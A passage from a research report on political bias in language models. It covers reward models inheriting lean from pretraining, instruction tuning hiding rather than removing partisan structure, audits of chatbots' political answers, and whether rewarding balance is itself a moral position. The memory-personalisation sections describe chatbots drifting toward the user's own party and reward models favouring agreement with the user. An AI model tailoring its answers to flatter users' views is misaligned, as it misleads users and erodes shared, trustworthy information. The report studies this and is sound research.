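*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) provides some early evidence that annotators are not the only source of political lean. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models trained on human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

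The researchers then trained new reward models on true and false statements instead of preferences. The statements covered everyday facts, science and Wikipedia entries, and the researchers removed the little political content they found. They trained language models of three sizes on each of four datasets, and the models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of the 12 combinations. The lean was usually stronger in larger models.

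The lean also varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model favoured the left on climate change, renewable energy and labour unions, and the right on taxation. A simple model that counted short runs of words reproduced the lean on only one of the four datasets, so differences in style don't explain most of it. Fulay and colleagues did not settle on a cause. But no annotator had expressed a political preference in this training data, so a reward model can evidently acquire a political lean without being trained on such preferences.

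A reward model's scores may partly reflect its base model, the language model it starts from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. For prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. An earlier study had looked at two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. It found that the Gemma-based model gave variations of "Love" the highest score, while the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest.

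To see whether this was part of a pattern, Christian and colleagues used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "family" and "friends". The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

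The researchers also found the difference in the language models themselves, including the versions that had only been through pretraining. They asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The formula for the ideal trained model gives an answer when turned round:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{P_{\text{Llama}}(y)}{P_{\text{Gemma}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

Unlikely words can have huge ratios that make no difference in practice, so the researchers gave more weight to words that at least one of the models might use. "Freedom" then ranked highest, and only a formatting symbol ranked below "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of differently sized Llama and Gemma models.

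Finally, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training and then persisted. Larger datasets reduced it further, and about 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to offset it. Even then, reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, remained different from the other two. A pair of reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, perhaps because their method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

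This experiment reversed Ali and colleagues' by keeping the judgements fixed and changing the language model. It is strong evidence that the same annotators' judgements can produce reward models with different values. But the test used one-word answers about abstract goods, so we don't know how much the difference would change the score of an answer about abortion or autonomous weapons. A preference for "Freedom", for example, could favour either side of many political disputes.

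Pretraining can influence a chatbot in two ways. The reward model's scores partly reflect its own base model, and the chatbot's answers also depend on how likely each answer was before preference training. If the reward model and the chatbot start from related language models, both influences may favour the same answers. Recruiting a more representative pool of annotators does not change either base model.

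### Neutral wording and what lies beneath it

Hoffmann and colleagues' work with PaLM 2 showed that training can still change how a model handles politics on the surface. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined what happens inside a model when its answers become balanced. Tam compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Meta had only pretrained one version, and had also trained the other, called Instruct, on example answers and preferences.

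In earlier work, Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the Instruct version and recorded the numbers it computed partway through. A simple classifier could separate Republican from Democratic tweets by their position along one direction in those numbers. In the new study, Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences and measured where each sentence fell along that direction.

The pretrained version's completions were often partisan. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and another completion said that Medicare for All would be a disaster for the American people. The Instruct version's completions described abortion as a complex and sensitive topic, with arguments for and against, and Medicare for All as a policy proposal. The range of positions along the partisan direction was less than a quarter as wide in the Instruct version.

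Tam also broke the models' internal numbers down into thousands of components and picked out five that seemed to represent political content, such as attacks on President Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. All five were inactive in Instruct on all 84 prompts. Tam then strengthened two of them while the models wrote. On a prompt about diversity programmes, strengthening the component for attacks on Biden made the pretrained version call the programmes "a joke", but Instruct still described them neutrally.

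However, Instruct still represented the partisan distinction. In the earlier work, pushing Instruct along the whole partisan direction produced partisan text and reversed its stance. Tam concludes that training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's answers without removing it, and that the neutrality is therefore fragile.

A model needs information about which arguments belong to which side to summarise both fairly, so the continued presence of this structure is not in itself a bias. The concern is how easily ordinary use could bring out partisan answers, and users can't alter a model's internal numbers as researchers can. The measurements of the pretrained version are also less reliable, because the partisan direction came from Instruct. Because the two versions differ by all of Meta's later training, comparing them can't show whether annotators' choices, example answers or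 company rules produced the balanced wording.

Tam's results may help explain why studies disagree about how strongly chatbots lean politically. Many tests make a model agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced answer. Forced-choice and open-ended tests are both reasonable, but they measure different things, and a model that leans left when it has to choose may still present both sides when it can write freely.

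### What current chatbots say when asked

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

| Chatbot | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
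| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 questions, so one answer would change a chatbot's figure by about three percentage points.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a 2026 article on the forum LessWrong, details a large flaw in the test. The Post had instructed the chatbots to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room to present two sides. It also counted some positions as right-leaning that most Republicans reject, such as using the military to conquer territory for resources.

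The post repeats the test on two of the chatbots, gets results similar to the Post's, and then relaxes the conditions one at a time. The last step keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
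| Washington Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No added instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 16% | 0% |

Even the Post's instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to affect the answers, perhaps because the word "essay" prompts a model to argue for one side, although that result was within the margin of error. None of the instructions mentioned politics. The Post's figures are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary users see, though they may show which argument a model gives when it has room for only one.

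An answer can also include both sides and still favour one. Under a stricter test of the same answers, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's answers still contained serious consideration of the right's arguments. AI judges from OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers, with some checks by the author, so the judges may share the chatbots' leanings. The results are consistent with PARETO, where most of the default responses were more popular with liberals.

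These comparisons are weak evidence about annotators, because the chatbots differ in many other ways. The LessWrong post suggests seven reasons for the lean, including deference to expert consensus, an international outlook and developers' blind spots, but not annotators' preferences. That is one person's judgement, but none of the published results on deployed chatbots contradict it.

The evidence about developers' policies is slightly better. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots tested, only Grok had changed noticeably in response to Washington's shifting politics. The Decoder adds that Grok gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on trans rights in the Post's test, in line with Elon Musk's public position, and infers that somebody at xAI intervened on that topic. A company can probably change particular answers this way, but changing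 the overall lean seems harder. Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other chatbots, or from their answers, and the same could be true of Arya.

### When the answer depends on who is asking

Tests like the Post's don't account for differences in the answers a chatbot gives to different users. ChatGPT has a memory feature that can draw on a user's earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an audit of this feature by researchers at Princeton. Between October 31 and November 3, in the last days before the US midterm elections, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The questions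 covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice and two answers can differ in slant by chance. Two AI judges rated every answer on the scale used in Princeton's post-election audit, from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), and were not told which answers had used memory. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers took the average difference in slant between answers with and without memory and subtracted the average difference between answers under the same setting.

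That effect was real but small, at 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone barely changed.

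Individual answers could change much more. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0. Personalisation brought this answer closer to neutral because the default had favoured the Democrats.

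The researchers say these preliminary numbers may change. The participants came from only five states and were willing to install the extension. Even with ChatGPT's memory off, the model can often still access a user's name and general location, so the audit may underestimate total personalisation.

Personalisation can move answers away from a pooled default even if every annotator's judgement stays the same. The pool shapes scores for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. With memory, the model also receives information $m$ about the user, and the ideal trained model becomes

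$$P(y \mid x, m) \propto P_0(y \mid x, m)\, e^{r(x, m, y)/\beta},$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before preference training. Both parts can change with $m$. A user's earlier remarks make some continuations more likely, because people who say one thing often go on to say another. The score can also change if annotators have rewarded responses that agree with the views in a conversation.

In the constructed pool of annotators from the previous section, the balanced response about AI target selection scored 0.14 above the response opposing it and 0.69 above the one supporting it. Suppose the reward model has also learned to add 0.36 to a response that agrees with the user, a gap that matches the 59% win rate of the more agreeable responses in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If the chatbot has a stored memory that the user opposes AI target selection, the opposing response scores 0.22 above the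 balanced one. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the chatbot would choose the opposing response about nine times as often as the balanced one. For a user who supports AI target selection, the supporting response gets the same bonus but still scores 0.33 below the balanced one.

An opponent would therefore usually get a one-sided answer and a supporter a balanced one, from the same annotators and the same reward model. A test with memory off would show only the balanced default. The size of the bonus is an assumption, and real reward models may respond to memory differently. Elle found that describing a person's demographics barely changed reward models' scores. If that also holds for newer reward models and for the richer information in memory, most of the personalisation must come from the language model's own predictions about the user, which pretraining influences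 heavily. Tam similarly suggests that signs of a user's party could build up during a conversation and shift a model's answers, but has not tested this.

Cen, one of the researchers behind an MIT study of chatbots' election answers, told Fortune (2025) that it could be better for a chatbot to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape later ones. Everyone would then get the pooled default at first. But a user who replied with an opinion would give the chatbot the same kind of information that memory supplies, so its later answers could still drift towards that user's side.

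## Whether rewarding balance takes a side

A developer doesn't have to leave contested questions to its annotators' opinions. It can tell them to reward balanced responses, as Google did when it trained PaLM 2. This looks like a way of staying out of politics, because the developer never has to say who is right about abortion or autonomous weapons. But there is an argument that a reward for balance is itself a moral position:

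1. Someone must decide which questions are open, since balance is appropriate only for those.
2. Someone must decide which positions on an open question count as sides.
3. Giving these sides equal standing rejects the view of people who think that one of them should not get a hearing.
4. A reward for balance therefore favours some moral outlooks over others.

Three imaginary readers of the prompt "Should armed forces let AI systems select targets?" can help test the argument. A pacifist thinks all killing in war is wrong. A defence planner thinks his country would lose a war without these systems. A lawyer accepts software that proposes targets for a person to approve, but not weapons that kill without approval.

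### Which questions are open

The pacifist considers the question of whether software should select targets closed, because she thinks it wrongly assumes that anyone should be selecting them. The planner considers it closed in the other direction and thinks the only real question is how to test the systems. The lawyer sees two questions and has a firm answer to each. A developer who labels the prompt as contested therefore disagrees with all three on some point.

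Opinion surveys would not determine which questions to treat as contested. In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, participants rejected autonomous killing more firmly as a principle than as a particular weapon. A developer who took near-consensus to settle a question would treat autonomous killing as settled when a user asked about the principle but as contested when a user asked about the weapon.

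Researchers who test for balance also have to decide which questions are open. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, wanted models to present several viewpoints on political opinions but answer questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights directly. They describe these choices as subjective. By their standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too cautious, because it presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of the human rights questions and avoided another 16.7%. Someone who regards the declaration as one political doctrine among others would consider that caution appropriate. The declaration also includes a right to life, so the pacifist could ask why that right is treated as settled while the selection of people to kill is treated as open.

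Rewarding balance seems to require a developer to decide which questions are open, because rewarding it on every question would treat the shape of the earth as unsettled.

### Which positions count as sides

The balanced response from earlier in this report gives the planner's case fairly well. It leaves out the pacifist's case, even though she opposes AI target selection. The response's argument against AI target selection is that a machine's choice leaves nobody responsible and violates human dignity, which suggests that a human's choice would be better. The pacifist objects to either one choosing targets. Each side of the response includes part of the lawyer's view, but neither states her actual position.

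Adding more positions would help, but a response can't include them all. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute who deserves inclusion as a side, and suggest deciding by group size. In the method they point to, proportionally representative clustering, a developer picks a number of sides, $k$, and any like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population is guaranteed representation. With two sides, a group needs half the population to be guaranteed a place. If 8% of people were pacifists, they would be guaranteed one only if the response covered at least 13 sides.

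This method includes positions because people hold them, regardless of how good the arguments for them are. The developer doesn't have to judge which views are reasonable, but still has to choose $k$ and the population. Pacifism might be included if the population is one country and left out if it is a neighbouring one.

A compromise between the extremes isn't neutral either. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, gives a numerical example. Suppose one person wants the state to provide −4 units of something and another wants 6. Providing 1 unit is equally far from what each wants. But if a third person wants exactly 1, providing 1 favours that person, and no number is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 would make the distances differ by only about 1%, but nobody wants 1,000.

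On the military prompt, a response recommending that software propose targets and people approve them would take the lawyer's view. A refusal would resemble the 1,000 units, because it treats everyone alike by giving nobody what they want. Iwasa's example is less of a problem for a response that describes several positions without recommending one, because that response doesn't have to pick a point on the scale. But it still has to leave some positions out, so the second premise holds too.

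### Whether everyone deserves a hearing

The pacifist may think that a respectful summary of the case for faster killing makes that case respectable. The lawyer may think the same about autonomous weapons, though not about software that proposes targets. The planner may not want his soldiers' chatbot to give them reasons for refusing to fight. If any of them thinks this way, training that rewards balance will lower the score of the response that person considers best.

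People with firm views on a contested topic don't have to see balance as taking a side against them. A pacifist can believe that every war is wrong and still want chatbots to present both cases, perhaps because she expects to win the argument. A balanced response conflicts with her views only if she also believes that people who disagree with her should not get a hearing.

The third premise is therefore true of fewer people than it may seem, and the conclusion is narrower too. A reward for balance takes a side on how to discuss autonomous weapons, though not directly on the weapons themselves. It favours people who value open debate over people who think that some positions don't deserve one. Fisher and colleagues similarly accept that the very idea of political neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility.

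### False balance

Balance can also mislead people about the evidence, and newspaper coverage of global warming is a well-documented case. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it. During those years, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change grew steadily more confident that people were contributing. A reader who took equal attention as a sign of equal support would have misunderstood the state of the science, even though the reporters were following a professional norm of fairness and may have quoted everyone accurately.

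To show that coverage is falsely balanced, a critic needs independent evidence that one side has better support. In climate science, measurements and published research provide that evidence. On the military prompt, only the factual claims can be checked this way. If a trial showed that a targeting system mistook civilians for combatants twice as often as soldiers did, a response should report that result instead of giving equal space to both sides of the dispute over the system's accuracy.

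The pacifist might also call a response on matters of value falsely balanced, because she thinks the arguments for killing are terrible, and the planner might say the same about the arguments from dignity. Neither has evidence that the other would have to accept. A sensible policy would state the evidence as it stands and balance only the disagreement that remains.

What the user asked for also matters. Fisher and colleagues also tested models on 17 political conspiracy theories. In response to good-faith questions, such as requests for the arguments for and against a theory, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 82.4% of the time, which the researchers counted in its favour. A user who asks for both sides isn't misled by getting them if the response makes clear how weak the evidence for one of them is. But Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can make the less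 credible one look just as valid. They add that the quality of the available information may differ between political viewpoints, so pursuing neutrality could bring more misinformation into a model's answers.

Stray and colleagues are less worried about repeating bad ideas. They argue that an idea with enough followers to cause a recognisable controversy is no longer fringe, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy. They make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence. They also suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. That may well be true, but rewarding approval from both sides can still favour a less accurate answer, as in the earlier carbon tax example.

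### Neutral aims, reasons and effects

Even if a reward for balance suits some outlooks better than others, its defenders can say that it is neutral in the sense that matters. Political philosophers have long argued about this in connection with the state. Many liberals think that a government should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and this could mean at least three things:

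- **Neutrality of aim:** the government does not intend to favour one idea of a good life over another.
- **Neutrality of justification:** the reasons it gives for a policy do not assume that one idea is better than another.
- **Neutrality of effect:** its policies leave every idea equally able to attract and keep followers.

The American philosopher John Rawls, probably the best-known liberal in this debate, gave up on neutrality of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought it impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence the social climate. A developer could hardly promise it either, since a balanced response about autonomous weapons will persuade some readers and may move more of them to one side than the other.

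A reward for balance could still be neutral in aim, if the developer isn't trying to help either side, and neutral in justification, if the reason is that supporters and opponents should both be able to use the product. A policy can have one kind of neutrality without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a state that promotes one religion to keep the peace. Peace is a neutral reason, but the state still aims to promote a religion. Similarly, a developer with military customers might reward balance because it expects balanced responses to make the public more comfortable with autonomous weapons. It could give fairness as its reason, and outsiders would have trouble discovering its aim.

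This reply accepts all three premises but rejects the conclusion, on the grounds that a policy can suit some people better than others without taking a side. The weak point is the claim that the justification for the policy is neutral. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who argues that any case for neutral politics relies on a particular idea of what politics is for, which a theocrat, for example, would reject. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* makes the related point that a principle of neutrality based on equality or personal autonomy can't be neutral about all values. A developer could accept this and claim neutrality only about autonomous weapons, while openly favouring debate about them.

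The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality, which he defined as helping or hindering each side to the same degree, isn't the same as fairness. He borrowed an example from Alan Montefiore about a father whose two children are quarrelling. If the father stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win, and his neutrality will not seem fair to the younger one.

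Raz also doubted that we can tell which action is neutral. Uruguay had no ties with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose it could have supplied something useful that only one of them lacked. Uruguay would have broken neutrality, as usually understood, by starting to send supplies. But if withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay also failed to be neutral by sending nothing. Whether it was neutral depends on the baseline we compare its behaviour with, and Raz saw no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

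The same problem affects the balanced response about AI target selection. Suppose an army already uses the technology and hardly anyone has discussed it. A balanced response helps opponents more than saying nothing would, because it tells readers about objections they have never heard, but it helps the army more than a response written by an opponent would. If a treaty had banned the technology, the same words would help people who wanted to lift the ban.

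Wojciech Sadurski replied that we should judge neutrality by what the parties could reasonably have expected. Most people might expect a general-purpose chatbot to present both cases, so a balanced response would be neutral. Iwasa objects that reasonable expectations vary with people's assumptions. The pacifist may have assumed a chatbot that refuses to help with violence would not present a case for it either.

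### Approximating neutrality

Iwasa thinks Raz showed that a state can't even approximate neutrality. Fisher and colleagues are more hopeful, and quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". These readings are less opposed than they sound, because although the choice of a baseline is not a matter of degree, one response can depart less than another from a baseline we have already chosen.

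Fisher and colleagues agree that full neutrality is impossible. They argue that moderate views are political positions too, and that doing nothing favours whichever side is stronger. Training data and annotators have biases, and a model that was neutral on average could still give slanted answers because its answers vary at random. They propose eight ways of approximating neutrality. The first four are for a single response, the next three for a whole AI system, and the last for all the systems on the market. The examples below apply them to the military prompt.

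| Approximation | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help |
| Avoidance | It describes existing weapons without answering the question | Users may be frustrated, and the choice of facts can hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable position | Answers are long, someone must define "reasonable", and false balance is a risk |
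| Output transparency | It may argue for one side but labels the answer as slanted | A labelled answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same kind of answer | It ignores users' particular needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own view | Users hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's political leanings | Users who know about a slant can still be influenced by it |
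| Neutrality through diversity | Companies offer models with different slants | Users may be confused, and some of the models may be unsafe |

A balanced response is an example of reasonable pluralism, one of the eight approximations of neutrality. The eight can't all approximate the same ideal, because some require opposite behaviour. Uniform neutrality would give the pacifist and the planner the same answer, while reflective neutrality would give each an answer that agreed with them, which other researchers would call sycophancy.

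Fisher and colleagues also rate the approximations on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over what they see. They rate refusal high on safety, clarity and fairness but low on usefulness and control. They rate reasonable pluralism high on usefulness, fairness and control but low on safety and clarity. A developer who cares most about safety could therefore reasonably choose refusal on the military prompt, while one who cares most about control could choose a balanced response. Fisher and colleagues thus concede the premises and most of the conclusion. They reply that some departures from neutrality are smaller or less harmful than others, and that developers should be open about which ones they choose.

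These differences can be large. When the researchers asked for opinions on political questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in about 21%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and it agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time, so small differences in these figures mean little. The researchers suggest that developers publish a "political nutrition label" for each model, listing its leanings and their possible sources, including who gave the human feedback.

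### Balance as a source of trust

Stray and colleagues instead start by asking what neutrality is for, and they take their answer from research on mediation, where neutrality keeps the trust of both sides. People who disagree about autonomous weapons can at least argue from the same information if they trust the same source. If each side has its own chatbot, they may lose that shared information. In PARETO, participants who approved of a response also tended to trust the AI behind it and say they would use it again. But the study can't show whether this trust would last through months of hearing from the other side.

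In this defence, Stray and colleagues concede that rewarding balance takes a side, but argue that the side is a good one. They accept that someone must choose the issues and the sides, and that there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy. They also mention that a mediator with close ties to one side can sometimes settle a conflict, so trust may not always require neutrality. But they claim that society needs some widely trusted sources. The pacifist could agree and still dislike what such a source tells people about war. She could also reject the claim if she thinks stopping the weapons matters more than keeping a shared source of information.

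Montefiore's example of the two children suggests the objection that equal treatment can help the stronger side. Stray and colleagues give three answers. First, less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives a minority more influence than its numbers would. Second, favouring one side would drive the other away from the shared source. Third, people often disagree about which side is more powerful.

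The first answer works only if the less powerful people are one of the sides. The people with the most to lose from AI target selection may be civilians living near the targets, often in another country. A survey of supporters and opponents in the country that owns the weapons would weigh both sides equally but leave these civilians out. To add them as a third group, the developer would first have to decide that their approval counts.

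### What gives annotators a say

If a reward for balance is a choice between values, it matters who has the right to make that choice. Annotators don't have that right merely because their judgements enter the reward signal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators might have when they compare responses. Under the extension model, they apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. Under the evidence model, they give the designers evidence about the world or about what a community believes. Under the authority model, they decide on behalf of the public, and the designers have a reason to comply even if they disagree.

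Each model requires different annotators, instructions and ways of handling disagreement. The table applies the models to the military prompt, with separate rows for the two kinds of evidence.

| Model | Whom to select | What to ask | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge sample responses as the designers would | "Which response best fits our policy on military questions?" | Treat it as error, and overrule or replace annotators who differ from the designers |
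| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, such as weapons testers | "Given what you know, is this claim about error rates true?" | Treat it as a sign that someone is wrong, and usually go with the majority |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample of the community | "Would most people here consider this response fair?" | Record the percentages, because the split is the finding |
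| Authority | A random, representative sample of the people concerned | "Should the model give this response?" | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

Going with the majority makes sense for facts because of a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If an odd number $n$ of annotators judge independently and each has a probability $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

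$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With $p$ at 0.6, a majority vote of three annotators is right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers $p$ to 0.4, the vote of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, so a large pool doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge. The theorem doesn't help when there is no accepted fact to be right about. If 60 of 101 annotators prefer the balanced response to the one against AI target selection, the developer learns how the pool divides but not which response is better.

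Under the authority model, that majority could carry some weight, but Coyne's conditions are demanding. A lone annotator has no authority. A group might have some if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to be bound by its decisions. For the military prompt, it isn't obvious which population the group should represent. An American sample has little claim to decide what a chatbot tells people in Taiwan or Yemen about weapons that might be used to defend or kill them.

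In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) had already drawn a related distinction between prescribing exactly what a term such as "harmless" means and leaving annotators to interpret it. Prescriptive instructions fit the extension model, while open ones fit either a survey of opinion or an exercise of authority. Coyne's framework adds the question of whether the developer has to follow the result.

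### Why mixing the models causes trouble

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Suppose a company recruits 1,000 people at random to decide how its chatbot should answer the military prompt. Of these, 600 prefer the balanced response, 250 the response against and 150 the response in favour. The company's own policy is to reward balance, and it removes annotators who disagree with its sample answers, so only the 600 who prefer balance remain. The company could then announce that a randomly recruited panel had unanimously endorsed its policy, when it had in fact removed everyone who disagreed. Coyne warns that companies can use such misdescriptions to shift responsibility for a model's answers onto annotators who never had the power to decide.

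Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because annotators can't follow both the designers' views and an independent standard when the two differ. They are compatible if the designers want to match that standard, for example by reporting error rates correctly. Evidence and authority combine more easily. People obey a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because of how courts choose jurors.

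Published projects don't always stick to one model of the annotator's role. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and how they screened annotators mostly fits that aim. But they also asked applicants how well they could recognise content that was sensitive for different groups, which treats annotators as a source of evidence. They told annotators to reward "helpful, truthful, and harmless" responses but didn't specify whose idea of harm to use. On the military prompt, one annotator might follow what she thinks is company policy, another his own conscience, and a third her guess about public opinion. The reward model would treat all their choices alike. Coyne suggests that such unclear instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

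OpenAI's collective alignment study is easier to classify because the company kept the final decision about its rules. However representative the participants were, they only supplied evidence about public opinion, as participants do in any consultation that a company is free to ignore.

Coyne recommends using different models for different parts of the task. For the military prompt, weapons experts could check the factual claims, the company could decide on tone and length, and a representative sample could decide whether the chatbot should present both sides. Someone would still have to separate the factual issues from the political ones, and Coyne's own example shows how hard that is. He uses the authority model, in which the representative sample decides, for the question of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, although he accepts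 that who won has an objective answer. The sample could vote for refusal, and the chatbot would then have the public's approval to treat a settled fact as an open question.

There are also reasons to leave some decisions with the company. Coyne notes that the extension model keeps responsibility with the developer, so someone remains answerable for harm. But he thinks the community should have binding input on political controversies, because the answers affect so many people.

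A binding vote might give people on the losing side a reason to accept the choice, though it would not make the choice neutral. Coyne points out that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and have other chances to be in the majority. The planner and the lawyer might each win some votes about military AI. The pacifist would probably lose nearly all of them, so a developer that wanted her to accept the procedure would have to offer her more than another vote.
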